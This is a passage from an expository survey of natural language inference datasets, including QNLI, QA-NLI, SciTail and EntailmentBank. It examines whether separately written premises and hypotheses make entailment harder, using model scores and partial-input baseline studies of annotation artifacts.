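For example, the question might be "When did Marie Curie move to Paris?" A sentence saying that she left Warsaw for Paris in 1891 would be a positive case, and a sentence about her studies in Paris would be a negative one. Because the question replaces the hypothesis, the usual definition of entailment does not strictly apply, since a question cannot be "most likely true". The input also contains no proposed answer, so QNLI tests whether a model can find an answer more than whether it can check one. The model has to recognise that a sentence gives a date for the move, but it does not have to check whether the sentence supports 1891 or some other year.

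The way Wang and colleagues built QNLI also gave competitors a shortcut. The marked answer to a question lies in one sentence of the paragraph, so a system can compare all the candidate sentences for a question and label only the best one positive. Suppose a model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30 of containing the answer. If the system judges each separately, with a threshold of 0.5, it labels both negative. If one of them must be positive, it can label the first positive and the second negative, and it is probably right about both.

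Liu, Ott and colleagues described this practice in *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced the language model of that name. They noted that recent entries on GLUE's public leaderboard had used ranking, which made the task much simpler, and that the results were not comparable with those of the earlier model BERT. They used ranking for their own test entry to match the competition, but judged each pair separately on the development set. RoBERTa scored 94.7% on the development set and 98.9% on the test set. Ranking probably explains most of the difference, though some may come from the test entry's use of several models together.

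A weaker version of the shortcut is possible on SciTail, where every hypothesis has at least one supporting premise. A system that looked at all of a hypothesis's premises together could rely on that, but it could not assume that only one of them was supporting, since each hypothesis has between five and six supporting premises on average.

### Converting questions automatically

Rewording questions by hand is manageable for SciTail's 1,834 but not for hundreds of thousands. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) automated this rewording in three stages.

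They first wrote a rule-based program that used a parser to find the question word, the main verb and any helping verb, and then rearranged the sentence around the answer. For "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", the program had to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy", change "does go" to "goes" and add the missing "to". Small words such as "the" were hard to get right. English speakers say that someone works "at WHO" but "at the UN", and no simple rule covers the difference.

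Next, Demszky and colleagues paid online workers to write statements, some from scratch and some by correcting the program's drafts. Among 100 statements from each method, 97% of the corrected drafts were grammatical and complete, compared with 91% of those written from scratch. The researchers still used only statements written from scratch for evaluation, in case the drafts had influenced the workers' wording. Workers never saw the passage behind the question, so they could not add information from it to the statement.

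A neural network then learned to write statements for new questions from the resulting collection of about 100,000 questions, answers and statements. About 95% of the training examples came from SQuAD, and the rest from four other datasets. The table shows how often the rules and the network each matched a human writer's statement word for word, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It also shows how many of 100 pairs sampled from each dataset required a reader to combine several sentences of the passage.

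| Source | Kind of text | Rules: exact match | Network: exact match | Pairs needing several sentences |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MovieQA | Film plots | 38% | 44% | 25 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 49% | 49% | 34 |
| QAMR | Wikinews and Wikipedia | 54% | 57% | 0 |
| RACE | English exams | 30% | 44% | 85 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 45% | 53% | 27 |

The paper's text gives the network's exact-match range as 45% to 57%, although its detailed results go down to 44%. Exact match is a harsh measure, because a question often has several good rewordings. Human raters found that the network's statements left out little of importance, and gave them 3.9 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.6 for statements written by people.

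The rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", which is clumsy but clear. The network got that sentence right but turned "Johnson crashed into the wall" into "Johnson shot into the wall". The second mistake matters much more, because the passage may support the original answer but not the new statement, which would make the label wrong.

Demszky and colleagues applied their system to all five sources and released over 500,000 pairs as QA-NLI. Its main attraction is variety. In MultiNLI, the large set of elicited pairs from ten genres, only 2 of 100 sampled pairs needed several sentences, and SciTail's premises are single sentences by design. QA-NLI lacks the separate authorship that Khot and colleagues valued, since each premise is the passage its question is about. On average, 75% of the words in a SQuAD question also appear in its passage.

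### Why a wrong answer is not a contradiction

QA-NLI also differs from SciTail in labeling pairs without having people judge each one. A correct answer gives an entailment, and a wrong answer or an unanswerable question gives a non-entailment. Demszky and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to label wrong answers as contradictions or unanswerable questions as neutral.

If a passage says that Liz called Taylor, the wrong answer "Sue" to the question "Who called Taylor?" gives the hypothesis "Sue called Taylor". The passage doesn't support this hypothesis, but doesn't contradict it either, because Sue may have called as well. An unanswerable question can also lead to a contradiction. In an example from the paper, a text reports only that a score was negative, so the question "What was the exact score?" can't be answered, but the text still contradicts the answer "10".

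Even the two-label version is only approximately right. Demszky and colleagues had workers rate how likely each hypothesis was, given the passage, for 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect MovieQA answers. Workers rated more than 90% of the hypotheses from correct answers as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from incorrect answers as not likely to be true. Judged by these ratings, the automatic labels would be wrong for up to roughly 15% of this sample.

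One probable reason is that people taking a multiple-choice test pick the best answer, but a statement made from a single answer omits the other options. If Liz called Taylor to ask for money, a test might count "to talk to him" as a wrong answer to "Why did Liz call Taylor?", even though the statement "Liz called Taylor to talk to him" is true. SciTail avoids this by leaving out wrong answers and having people judge the rest.

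Demszky and colleagues used the same MovieQA pairs to look for artifacts. They ranked words by how much more often each occurred with one label than its overall frequency would predict. In SNLI, words such as "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, and general words such as "outdoors" and "animal" with entailment. The MovieQA lists had no such pattern. Their top words for non-entailment were "all", "police", "york", "car" and "can". Hypothesis length also did little to predict the label.

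This is encouraging, but it covers only one of the five sources and two simple kinds of clue. The complete dataset may also contain a cruder clue, the type of text. Only MovieQA and RACE come with wrong answer choices, so most pairs from the other three sources are presumably entailments. A model trained on all five could then score well by recognising a news article or an encyclopaedia entry and predicting "entailment" without comparing the text with the hypothesis.

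Language models have since made the conversion much easier. Keinan and Tsarfaty's Hebrew dataset from 2026 has the same basic design as QA-NLI, but a general-purpose language model did the conversion without handwritten rules or 100,000 training examples. A fluent model can still change the meaning of a statement.

### EntailmentBank: several sentences for one answer

SciTail discarded 43% of its questions because no single sentence supported the answer. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built a dataset for questions of this kind. EntailmentBank has 1,840 trees, each showing step by step how a set of simple facts leads to the answer of a school science question. Each step has to be an entailment by PASCAL's informal definition. A typical step combines two facts:

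- When a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected.
- A mirror is a kind of reflective object.
- **Conclusion:** When a light wave hits a mirror, the light wave will be reflected.

The conclusion can then serve as a premise for the next step. The last conclusion is the hypothesis, a statement made from the question and its correct answer. Neither fact about mirrors and light is enough to support the conclusion on its own. Under SciTail's rules, workers might have marked each one as partial support, and the pair would have been dropped from the dataset.

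Trees are slow to make. Three trained annotators built them from facts in WorldTree, an existing collection of science and general knowledge, and wrote any facts that were missing. A different annotator reviewed the steps. The work took about 20 minutes per question and some 600 hours in total. The trees contain 5,881 steps, or about 3.2 per tree. The introduction to the paper gives an average of 2.7, but 3.2 fits the total. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

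Dalvi and colleagues ask a model to build an entailment tree for a given hypothesis, rather than label pairs. The task has three versions. The easiest gives the model exactly the facts it needs, the second adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences, and the hardest requires the model to search the whole collection. A model with 11 billion parameters, large for 2021, built a perfect tree for 35% of the questions in the easiest version.

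That percentage may understate the model's ability, because the scoring accepts only the annotators' tree, apart from changes of order, and counts any other sound line of reasoning as an error. Dalvi and colleagues argue that such alternatives are unlikely when the model has few facts to choose from, and for the hardest version they removed sentences similar to those in the correct tree.

EntailmentBank has no neutral hypotheses because the annotators built every tree to entail its hypothesis. It tests whether a model can construct support for a correct answer, but not whether the model can detect that support is missing. The table compares it with the other collections.

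| Collection | Source of premises | Source of hypotheses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PASCAL challenge, question-answering part (2005) | Snippets returned by a question-answering system | Questions and answers reworded by annotators | Two annotators who agreed |
| Answer Validation Exercise (2006) | Texts that competing systems gave with their answers | Handwritten patterns filled with the systems' answers | Assessors' judgments of those answers |
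| RTE-6 (2010) | Sentences retrieved from news articles | Outputs of an earlier summarisation task | Annotators |
| SciTail (2018) | Sentences retrieved from the web | Science questions and correct answers, reworded by hand | At least four of five online workers |
| QNLI (2018) | Sentences from Wikipedia paragraphs | Questions, left unchanged | Whether the sentence contains the marked answer |
| QA-NLI (2018) | The passage that belongs to each question | Questions and answers, reworded automatically | Whether the answer is correct |
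| EntailmentBank (2021) | Facts from WorldTree and from annotators | Science questions and correct answers, as statements | None: every tree leads to its hypothesis |

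## Are the pairs harder because the texts were written separately?

A worker asked to write a true sentence based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" can just change "dogs" to "animals". Many other workers will make similar changes, so a model that learns a small set of them can recognise many entailments. Khot and colleagues argue that writing sentences this way limited the variety of language in earlier datasets. Someone writing a web page about sound waves wasn't working from an exam question, so the page and the question can differ in almost any way.

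The other part of the argument is that retrieval gives even neutral pairs high word overlap. But dataset makers could also get such pairs without separately written texts, by asking workers to reuse the premise's words in a hypothesis that doesn't follow from it.

Yin, Schütze and Roth (2018) repeat this argument in *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions*. They write that SciTail's premises and hypotheses arose "with no awareness of each other", and that this makes the dataset more challenging than others. The first scores on SciTail fit this explanation and several others, but later results mostly count against it.

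### Scores in early 2018

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The SNLI scores come from Yin and colleagues.

| Model | SciTail | SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority baseline | 60.4 | 34.3 |
| Word overlap | 70.6 | – |
| ESIM | 70.6 | 86.7 |
| Decomposable Attention | 72.3 | 86.8 |
| DGEM | 77.3 | – |
| AttentiveConvNet | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| DEISTE | 82.1 | 84.7 |

The word-overlap model measures how many of the hypothesis's words and short word combinations also appear in the premise. It has 20 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ESIM has 4.3 million and processes the words of both sentences in order before comparing them, yet it did no better. Decomposable Attention, which compares each word with similar words in the other sentence, scored less than two points higher. With 2,126 test pairs, chance could produce a difference of that size.

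Khot and colleagues concluded that these neural models "barely capture any semantics" on SciTail. On that dataset, Decomposable Attention covered 30% of the distance between the majority baseline and a perfect score, compared with 80% on SNLI.

But how hard SciTail looks depends heavily on the model. The scores of the four models tested on both datasets span about two points on SNLI and more than 11 on SciTail. ESIM scores 16 points lower on SciTail than on SNLI, while DEISTE scores less than three points lower.

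Tuning probably accounts for some of this. Yin and colleagues designed DEISTE for SciTail, and it scored 84.7% on SNLI with the same settings and 87.1% after they tuned the settings for SNLI. ESIM and Decomposable Attention, by contrast, were developed on SNLI. On SciTail, both scored lower than a model given only the premise, which reached 73.4%, so comparing the two texts evidently helped them little.

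### How DGEM and DEISTE compare the texts

Khot and colleagues tried to do better with their own model, the Decomposed Graph Entailment Model (DGEM). It uses Open IE, a program that extracts statements of who did what to whom, to break the hypothesis into parts and the relations between them. It then checks whether the premise supports each part and relation. In "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes", the parts include "stems", "transport" and "a system of tubes", and a relation labelled "through" connects "transport" to "a system of tubes".

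To check a part, DGEM represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. It then goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the vector of each word *j* in the part with the vector of each premise word *k*, which gives a similarity score, h_j · p_k.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: w_jk = exp(h_j · p_k) / Σ_k′ exp(h_j · p_k′). For "tubes", most of the weight should fall on "tubes" in the premise.
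3. It averages the weights over the words in the part and uses them to form a weighted average of the premise's word vectors.
4. A small neural network compares this average with the average vector of the part and scores the two labels, entailment and neutral.

To check a relation, DGEM uses the same weights to locate both parts in the premise. This time it takes the vectors from an LSTM, a network that processes the premise in order, so each vector also reflects the surrounding words. Another small network combines these vectors with a vector for the relation's label. The final score is the average over parts plus the average over relations.

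Without the relations, DGEM's test accuracy fell from 77.3% to 70.8%, about the same as word overlap. Khot and colleagues take the drop as evidence that structure matters. It may well matter, but the relation check is also the only part of DGEM that uses the context of the premise's words. Removing the check removes both the relations and the context, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

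DEISTE, which needs no Open IE, compares every premise word with every hypothesis word and gives more weight to words that lack a good match. A word's weight is 1 / (1 + m), where m is its highest similarity to any word in the other sentence, so the weight is 0.5 for a perfect match and 1 for a similarity of zero. This weighting suits SciTail, where a single unmatched word can decide the label. For example, DGEM wrongly predicted that a premise about water vapour supported a hypothesis calling it an "invisible gas", although the premise did not mention invisibility.

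DEISTE also records the position of each word's best match in the other sentence, which should help to distinguish "the cop shot the thief" from "the thief shot the cop". Removing these positions lowered the score by only 0.8 points, while removing the information about the matched words lowered it by 7.2. Word order apparently mattered less than DGEM's result might suggest, although DEISTE still processes words in groups of three and so keeps some of the order.

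The two teams' error lists point to different sources of difficulty. Khot and colleagues examined 20 of DGEM's mistakes on the development set and attributed 35% to faulty structure from Open IE. Only 10% required subtle reasoning. Yin and colleagues cite the premise "Front – The boundary between two different air masses", where DEISTE failed to treat the dash as "is called". This example fits the argument about separate authors quite well, since a worker rewording a caption would be unlikely to write a glossary entry.

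### Older methods turned out to be good enough

SciTail scores were low in early 2018 but rose within the year. In August, *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann, 2018) reported 85.1% on SciTail for InferSent, a fairly simple model from 2017. InferSent condenses each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, so it never matches individual words across the sentences. It scored 84.5% on SNLI. HBMP, the paper's extension of InferSent, scored 86.0% on SciTail and 86.6% on SNLI.

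Match-LSTM, a 2015 design, did almost as well. Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues (2019) got 84.2% with their version of it in *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain*. Neither InferSent nor match-LSTM uses a pretrained language model, and both predate SciTail.

The strongest evidence against the original difficulty claim is that the contrast between good scores on SNLI and poor ones on SciTail came from a few models, and other models of the same generation hardly show it. Measured from the baseline, Decomposable Attention covered 80% of the distance on SNLI but only 30% on SciTail. InferSent covered 76% on SNLI and 62% on SciTail, a much smaller gap.

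### Word overlap is almost the same

If workers who see a premise reuse its words, elicited pairs should share more words than separately written ones. Khot and colleagues measured the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, leaving out very common words. In SciTail the average was 0.67 for entailments and 0.48 for neutral pairs, compared with 0.65 and 0.45 in SNLI. The search seems to have restored about as much overlap as was lost by writing the texts separately.

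SciTail's neutral pairs look like entailments, as do SNLI's. The difference in word overlap between the two labels is 0.19 in SciTail and 0.20 in SNLI, so on average overlap helps a model about as much in one as in the other. This weakens the idea that SciTail is hard because of this resemblance. Khot and colleagues describe SciTail as "statistically similar to existing datasets" in this respect, but their abstract gives high word overlap as one reason for the difficulty. RTE-6, which also has retrieved premises, has an overlap of only 0.23 in its neutral pairs.

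These averages measure only shared vocabulary. Two sentences can share two-thirds of their words but arrange them very differently, and sentences by separate authors may well differ more in this way, which the averages would not show.

### Length, messy text, knowledge and labels

SciTail's sentences are longer than SNLI's. *A Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Low-Resource Natural Language Inference* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives average lengths of 20 words for SciTail's premises and 12 for its hypotheses, compared with 14 and 8 in SNLI. MultiNLI's pairs were elicited like SNLI's but are about as long as SciTail's, at 22 and 11 words. In the same paper, InferSent scored 84.5% on SNLI and 70.4% on MultiNLI, and ESIM scored 87.6% and 76.7%. Longer and more varied texts can evidently make entailment much harder even when the hypothesis writers have the premise in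 front of them.

Web text is also messier than captions. Open IE found at least one statement in 92.6% of SNLI's test premises but in only 85.8% of SciTail's. This is why DGEM takes its structure from the hypothesis alone. The messiness matters less for models like InferSent that don't use a program like Open IE.

The pairs may also be hard because they require scientific knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving match-LSTM information from ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense facts. The model's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.2%, or about 21 more correct pairs.

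They also argue that ConceptNet could help more than this gain suggests, because a model that used only ConceptNet correctly labelled almost 40% of the pairs that the text model got wrong. That is weak evidence, since with only two labels, random guessing would get about half of those pairs right. The small gain doesn't rule out a need for scientific knowledge, because ConceptNet contains mostly everyday facts.

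More knowledge can even make a model's answer differ from the official label. In one pair counted as an error for DEISTE, the premise is that the newton is the unit of force, and the hypothesis is that it is the unit of weight. The official label is neutral, but a reader who knows that weight is a force would probably accept the inference, and DEISTE also labeled it entailment.

SciTail's strict labeling rules probably made the dataset easier, since they left out cases of partial support, where one would expect a model to have trouble. Any difficulty from separate authorship had to show up despite this filtering.

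### Training size

SNLI has 23 times as many training pairs as SciTail, and neural models usually improve with more data. The most useful comparison comes from Liu, He and colleagues (2019), who trained BERT on random samples of both datasets in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*. BERT is a pretrained language model, meaning that it learned to predict missing words in a large amount of ordinary text before it saw any labelled pairs. The table gives its accuracy on the development sets, averaged over five samples.

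| Share of training data | SNLI pairs | SNLI accuracy | SciTail pairs | SciTail accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 549 | 52.5% | 23 | 51.2% |
| 1% | 5,493 | 78.1% | 235 | 82.2% |
| 10% | 54,936 | 86.7% | 2,359 | 90.5% |
| 100% | 549,367 | 91.0% | 23,596 | 94.3% |

Trained on 2,359 SciTail pairs, BERT covered about 81% of the distance from the majority baseline, which is 50.4% on SciTail's development set. Trained on 5,493 SNLI pairs, more than twice as many, it covered about 67%. So SciTail looks easier than SNLI when BERT has a similar amount of training data for each.

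BERT may have had an advantage, because the text it learned from probably resembles science sentences more than photo captions. For older models, the evidence on training size is less direct. Li and colleagues trained several models on small samples of SNLI, including one of 3,000 pairs, with 1,000 for each label. InferSent scored 63.9% after training on this sample, which is 45% of the distance. It covered 62% of the distance on SciTail, with eight times as much data, and 76% when trained on all of SNLI. The share rises with the amount of training data, as it would if training size were the main difference.

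ESIM doesn't fit this pattern. It covered 47% of the distance with 3,000 SNLI pairs, scoring 65.4%, but only 26% with all of SciTail, so a lack of data can't be the whole reason. Something about SciTail may have been especially hard for ESIM, or its settings may have suited the dataset badly. Poor settings seem more likely to me than a general effect of separate authorship, because InferSent and match-LSTM scored much better, but nobody can tell from these figures alone.

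### What a fair comparison would need

A proper test would change who wrote the hypotheses and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could take a few thousand web sentences about science as premises and pair each with two hypotheses on the same topic. A worker who had seen the premise and the wanted label would write one hypothesis. The other would come from an exam question whose author had never seen the premise.

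The two sets would then need to match in several ways:

- The same group of people should judge every pair, with the same labels and the same rule for dropping disagreements.
- Sentence length, word overlap and the share of each label should be about equal.
- The sets should have equal numbers of pairs and of distinct hypotheses, because many SciTail pairs share a hypothesis.
- Each model should get the same amount of tuning on both sets, and training should cover several sizes.

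Measuring human accuracy on both sets would also help, since unreliable labels alone can make a dataset hard for models. If models still did worse on the exam hypotheses after all these checks, separate authorship would be a good explanation. Khot et al. and Yin et al. compared only whole datasets, which differ in all these respects at once.

### From 77% to 98%

Pretrained language models soon scored much higher on SciTail. The table shows test accuracy for some of the main improvements, with the share of the distance from the majority baseline in brackets.

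| Model | SciTail | SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| InferSent | 85.1% (62%) | 84.5% (76%) |
| HBMP | 86.0% (65%) | 86.6% (80%) |
| GPT-1 | 88.3% (70%) | 89.9% (85%) |
| BERT, large version | 94.4% (86%) | 91.0% (86%) |
| MT-DNN, large version | 95.0% (87%) | 91.6% (87%) |
| MT-DNN with SMART | 95.2% (88%) | 91.7% (87%) |

OpenAI's GPT-1 reached 88.3% in June 2018, four months after DGEM reached 77.3%. Liu and colleagues' MT-DNN is BERT with further training on the nine GLUE tasks. *SMART* (2019) added a training method that discourages a model from changing its prediction when the input changes slightly. The gap between the two datasets had closed by the time of BERT's large version, even though SciTail had far less training data.

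The public leaderboard for Khot and colleagues' dataset ends with DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that scored 97.7% in October 2020, getting about 49 of 2,126 answers wrong. The Allen Institute for AI stopped accepting new entries in 2025, so the leaderboard has no results for more recent models.

Scores this high make SciTail nearly useless for ranking strong models, and some of the remaining errors may be debatable labels like the one for the newton. These scores show that a pretrained model with some 23,000 examples to learn from can handle separate authorship and high overlap, at least in the form SciTail combines them. They don't contradict what Khot and colleagues found about the models they tested, which did score poorly.

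### Language models without task training

Language models can now label pairs from an instruction alone, which removes the difference in training set size. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested five small open models this way, with zero to 15 worked examples in the prompt. The table gives each model's best result on SciTail and MultiNLI. The shares in brackets assume a baseline of one-third for MultiNLI.

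| Model | SciTail | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 87.1% (67%) | 68.9% (53%) |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 86.4% (66%) | 80.9% (71%) |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 74.6% (36%) | 80.7% (71%) |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 72.8% (31%) | 72.2% (58%) |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 61.4% (3%) | 50.4% (26%) |

These results give more support to the difficulty claim. All the models except Llama 3.1 covered less of the distance on SciTail than on MultiNLI, and for three of those four the difference is large. Some of the models may have seen MultiNLI during training, which would make that dataset look easier than it is.

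Part of the problem also comes from where a model draws the line between the two labels. Without examples, Phi-4-mini gave one of SciTail's labels 36 percentage points too often. A single example of an entailment cut the excess to 18 points. A model can be quite good at telling which pairs are better supported and still lose many points this way.

All five models are small by the standards of 2026, and the best is more than 10 points behind DeBERTa, which was trained on SciTail. Much larger models would probably do better, but their developers seldom report results on SciTail. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters on other entailment benchmarks and found that one, ANLI, was challenging even for the largest model.

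ANLI doesn't fit the idea that separate writing makes pairs hard. Its hypotheses were written by people who could see the premise and were trying to write something a model would get wrong. A model trained with the method from *SMART* scored only about 57% on ANLI, while the same paper reported 95.2% on SciTail. The writer's goal can evidently matter far more than whether the writer has seen the premise.

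## Does writing the two texts separately remove clues to the label?

SNLI workers knew which label they were writing for, and the label influenced their wording. A worker who needed a false caption for a photo of a footballer could simply write "The man is sleeping." Workers did this often enough that a hypothesis containing "sleeping" is probably a contradiction, whatever its premise.

SciTail contains clues to the label even though the people who wrote its exam questions and web pages had no label in mind. These clues are weaker than SNLI's and are mostly in the premise, whereas SNLI's are in the hypothesis.

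### Training a model on half of each pair

Researchers look for these clues with a partial-input baseline. They delete the same text, either the premise or the hypothesis, from every training and test pair, then train a new model from scratch on what remains and test it (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*). If the model clearly beats the majority baseline, the remaining text must contain information about the label.

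The best-known result comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which used fastText, a simple classifier based only on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. Given only the hypothesis, fastText labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, about twice the majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it labelled about 53% correctly, against a baseline of about 35%.

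To find the words responsible, they scored how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" scored high for contradiction. Many of the photos show dogs, so changing the animal to a cat was an easy way to make a caption false. General words such as "instrument" were associated with entailment, and words that add details or reasons, such as "tall" and "because", were associated with neutral.

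SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample captions included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick". Length is another clue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, probably because workers often made a true caption by deleting words from the original.

None of these words is common. Even the strongest markers of contradiction each appear in at most about 3% of contradictory hypotheses, so the 67% must come from many small habits combined. That makes the clues hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you delete every contradiction containing "no", the word will then mark the other two labels.

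### Ten datasets compared

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Adam Poliak and four colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using InferSent with the premise removed. They sorted the datasets into three groups: elicited, like SNLI; judged, in which people labelled automatically paired texts; and recast, which were converted from data for other language tasks with little human work. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how much of the distance from the majority baseline to a perfect score the model covered.

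| Group | Dataset | Hypothesis alone | Majority baseline | Share of distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.00% | 34.28% | 53% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (development set) | 55.52% | 35.45% | 31% |
| Judged | SciTail | 66.56% | 60.04% | 16% |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.61% | 57.26% | 13% |
| Judged | SICK | 56.87% | 56.87% | 0% |
| Judged | MPE | 42.40% | 42.40% | 0% |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.27% | 85.27% | 0% |
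| Recast | SPR | 86.57% | 65.44% | 61% |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.11% | 57.48% | 9% |
| Recast | DPR | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0% |

The judged datasets appear to contain far fewer clues to the label than the elicited ones, but Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. One reason for caution is that the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. On these, the model gave every pair the most frequent label, which may mean it had too little data to learn from.

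In SPR, the dataset with the strongest clues, general knowledge can reveal a hypothesis's label even when the wording gives nothing away. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a reader can tell without the premise that only the first is true. General knowledge helps little on SciTail, because nearly every hypothesis there is true whichever label the pair has.

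A model that gets only the hypothesis also has to give the same label to all the SciTail pairs that share it. It can therefore beat the baseline only if some hypotheses have a higher share of entailments than others and the wording helps to predict which. The baseline of 60.04% is probably a mistake for 60.40%, the figure that the label counts give. Compared with 60.40%, the model labels about 131 more test pairs correctly. The test set has only 171 questions, so two or three dozen of them could account for this gain.

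The gain is unlikely to be pure luck, though, because Yin and colleagues found a similar result with a different model. Their model scored 65.1% on the test set and 66.9% on the development set, where the majority baseline is 50.4%.

### On SciTail, the premise gives more away

Yin and colleagues also trained their model on the premise alone. The model was a plain convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. The table shows its test accuracy on both datasets.

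| Input | SciTail | SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (majority baseline) | 60.4% | 34.3% |
| Hypothesis alone | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Premise alone | 73.4% | 33.5% |

On the SciTail test set, the premise-only model scored higher than ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which had both texts. The result for Decomposable Attention was close, because on the development set it scored 75.4% against the premise-only model's 72.6%. ESIM scored lower than the premise-only model on both sets.

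Each SNLI caption appears about equally often with all three labels, so the premises alone were almost bound to contain no clues a model could learn. SciTail lacks this balance. A retrieved sentence can easily appear in only one pair, so its wording can correlate with the label.

The main clue to the label is in the premise in SciTail, rather than in the hypothesis as in SNLI, and it is weaker. A model given only the premise covers about 33% of the distance to a perfect score on SciTail, compared with 52% for a model given only the hypothesis on SNLI. Some of that difference may be due to SciTail's much smaller training set.

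A stronger model would probably find more clues to the label in SciTail's premises. On MultiNLI, accuracy from the hypothesis alone rose from about 53% with fastText to about 60% with a large pretrained model, and on SNLI it rose from 67% to about 72%. No one seems to have published a premise-only score on SciTail for a pretrained model, though the experiment would take few resources.

The clues in SciTail's hypotheses also seem to differ from those in SNLI's. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained a model on SNLI hypotheses alone and tested it on other datasets. The model beat the majority baseline on MultiNLI, which workers wrote in much the same way as SNLI, but scored below that baseline on SciTail.

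Belinkov and colleagues then tried to stop a full model from learning SNLI's clues by penalising it during training when its representation of the hypothesis revealed the label. This made no real difference on SciTail with the usual settings, but stronger settings raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.8%. A program that labels every SciTail pair neutral scores 60.4%, so the model trained on SNLI was of little use there with or without the penalty.

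### Where SciTail's clues might come from

Yin and colleagues left the cause to future work, and no later study seems to have tested an explanation. What follows is conjecture.

Clues in the hypothesis could arise because some facts are easier to support than others. Many web pages say in a single sentence that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, but far fewer say in one that plasma makes up the sun, the stars, lightning and the northern lights. A short statement of one common fact should therefore be entailed more often than a long statement with several parts, and a model could learn this without reading the premises.

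Some premises are unlikely to support any exam answer. An instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing doesn't assert anything about plants. Questions don't assert anything either, and the headings and broken fragments in SciTail assert very little. A sentence with an unexplained pronoun, such as "It rotates on its axis once every 60 Earth days", is also poor support for most general statements.

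"Once per day, the earth rotates about its axis", on the other hand, is the kind of fact that exams test. The search makes such sentences even stronger clues to the label. Every premise is in the dataset because it shares words with some question and its answer, so a premise that uses those words to state a textbook fact quite likely states the fact behind the answer.

The labelling rules may have made the clue even stronger, because dropping examples with partial support or split votes would have left mostly plain statements of fact under one label and obvious mismatches under the other.

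Researchers could easily check much of this by counting the questions, commands and fragments under each label, removing them, and training the premise-only model again. If its accuracy fell to near the baseline, those items would explain most of its earlier advantage over the baseline.

If the conjecture is right, the clues would partly hold outside the dataset. Definitions on the web probably support exam answers more often than instructions do, whereas "sleeping" suggests a false statement only when people have been asked to write false statements. But a model that uses such a clue isn't comparing the two texts, and an entailment benchmark is supposed to test whether it can.

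### Clues in other natural text

One dataset suggests that clues can arise without anyone writing sentences on request. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,700 pairs of sentences taken from papers in psychology, engineering and public health, divided equally among four labels: entailment, reasoning, contrasting and neutral. Two models had an average F-measure of about 78 out of 100 when given both sentences, and scored 54.6 and 56.5 when given only the second.

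I think the figures show that Shaik and colleagues' dataset has artifacts of this kind, though they conclude from the drop that it has none. Random guessing among four equally common labels would score about 25, so a model given only the second sentence still gets more than half of the way from guessing to its full score.

Choosing natural sentences by a rule can leave clues to the label. To find contrasting pairs, Shaik and colleagues looked for neighbouring sentences where the second began with a phrase like "However", then deleted the phrase. In one pair, the second sentence is a complaint that nobody has explored how well a rating system works for construction waste, and you can tell that it used to begin with "However". The same person presumably wrote both sentences, so this example doesn't test separate authorship.

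Deliberate attempts to remove clues have had mixed results. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tested pretrained language models on ten datasets, not including SciTail. Models given only one of the two texts beat chance by 19 percentage points on average. On a version of SNLI designed to be free of such clues, accuracy from the hypothesis alone was still 65.3%, against a baseline of 35.5%. Saxon and colleagues suggest that generating the new pairs introduced new clues.

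Their model also beat the baseline by four points on SICK, one of the small judged datasets, where InferSent had gained nothing. This suggests that some of the zeros in the earlier comparison may have been due to small datasets and a weaker model. When they trained a multilingual model on English hypotheses from MultiNLI and tested it on human translations into other languages, it still scored 55.0%, against a baseline of 33.3%. Much of the clue must therefore be in what the workers chose to write about, not just in particular English words.

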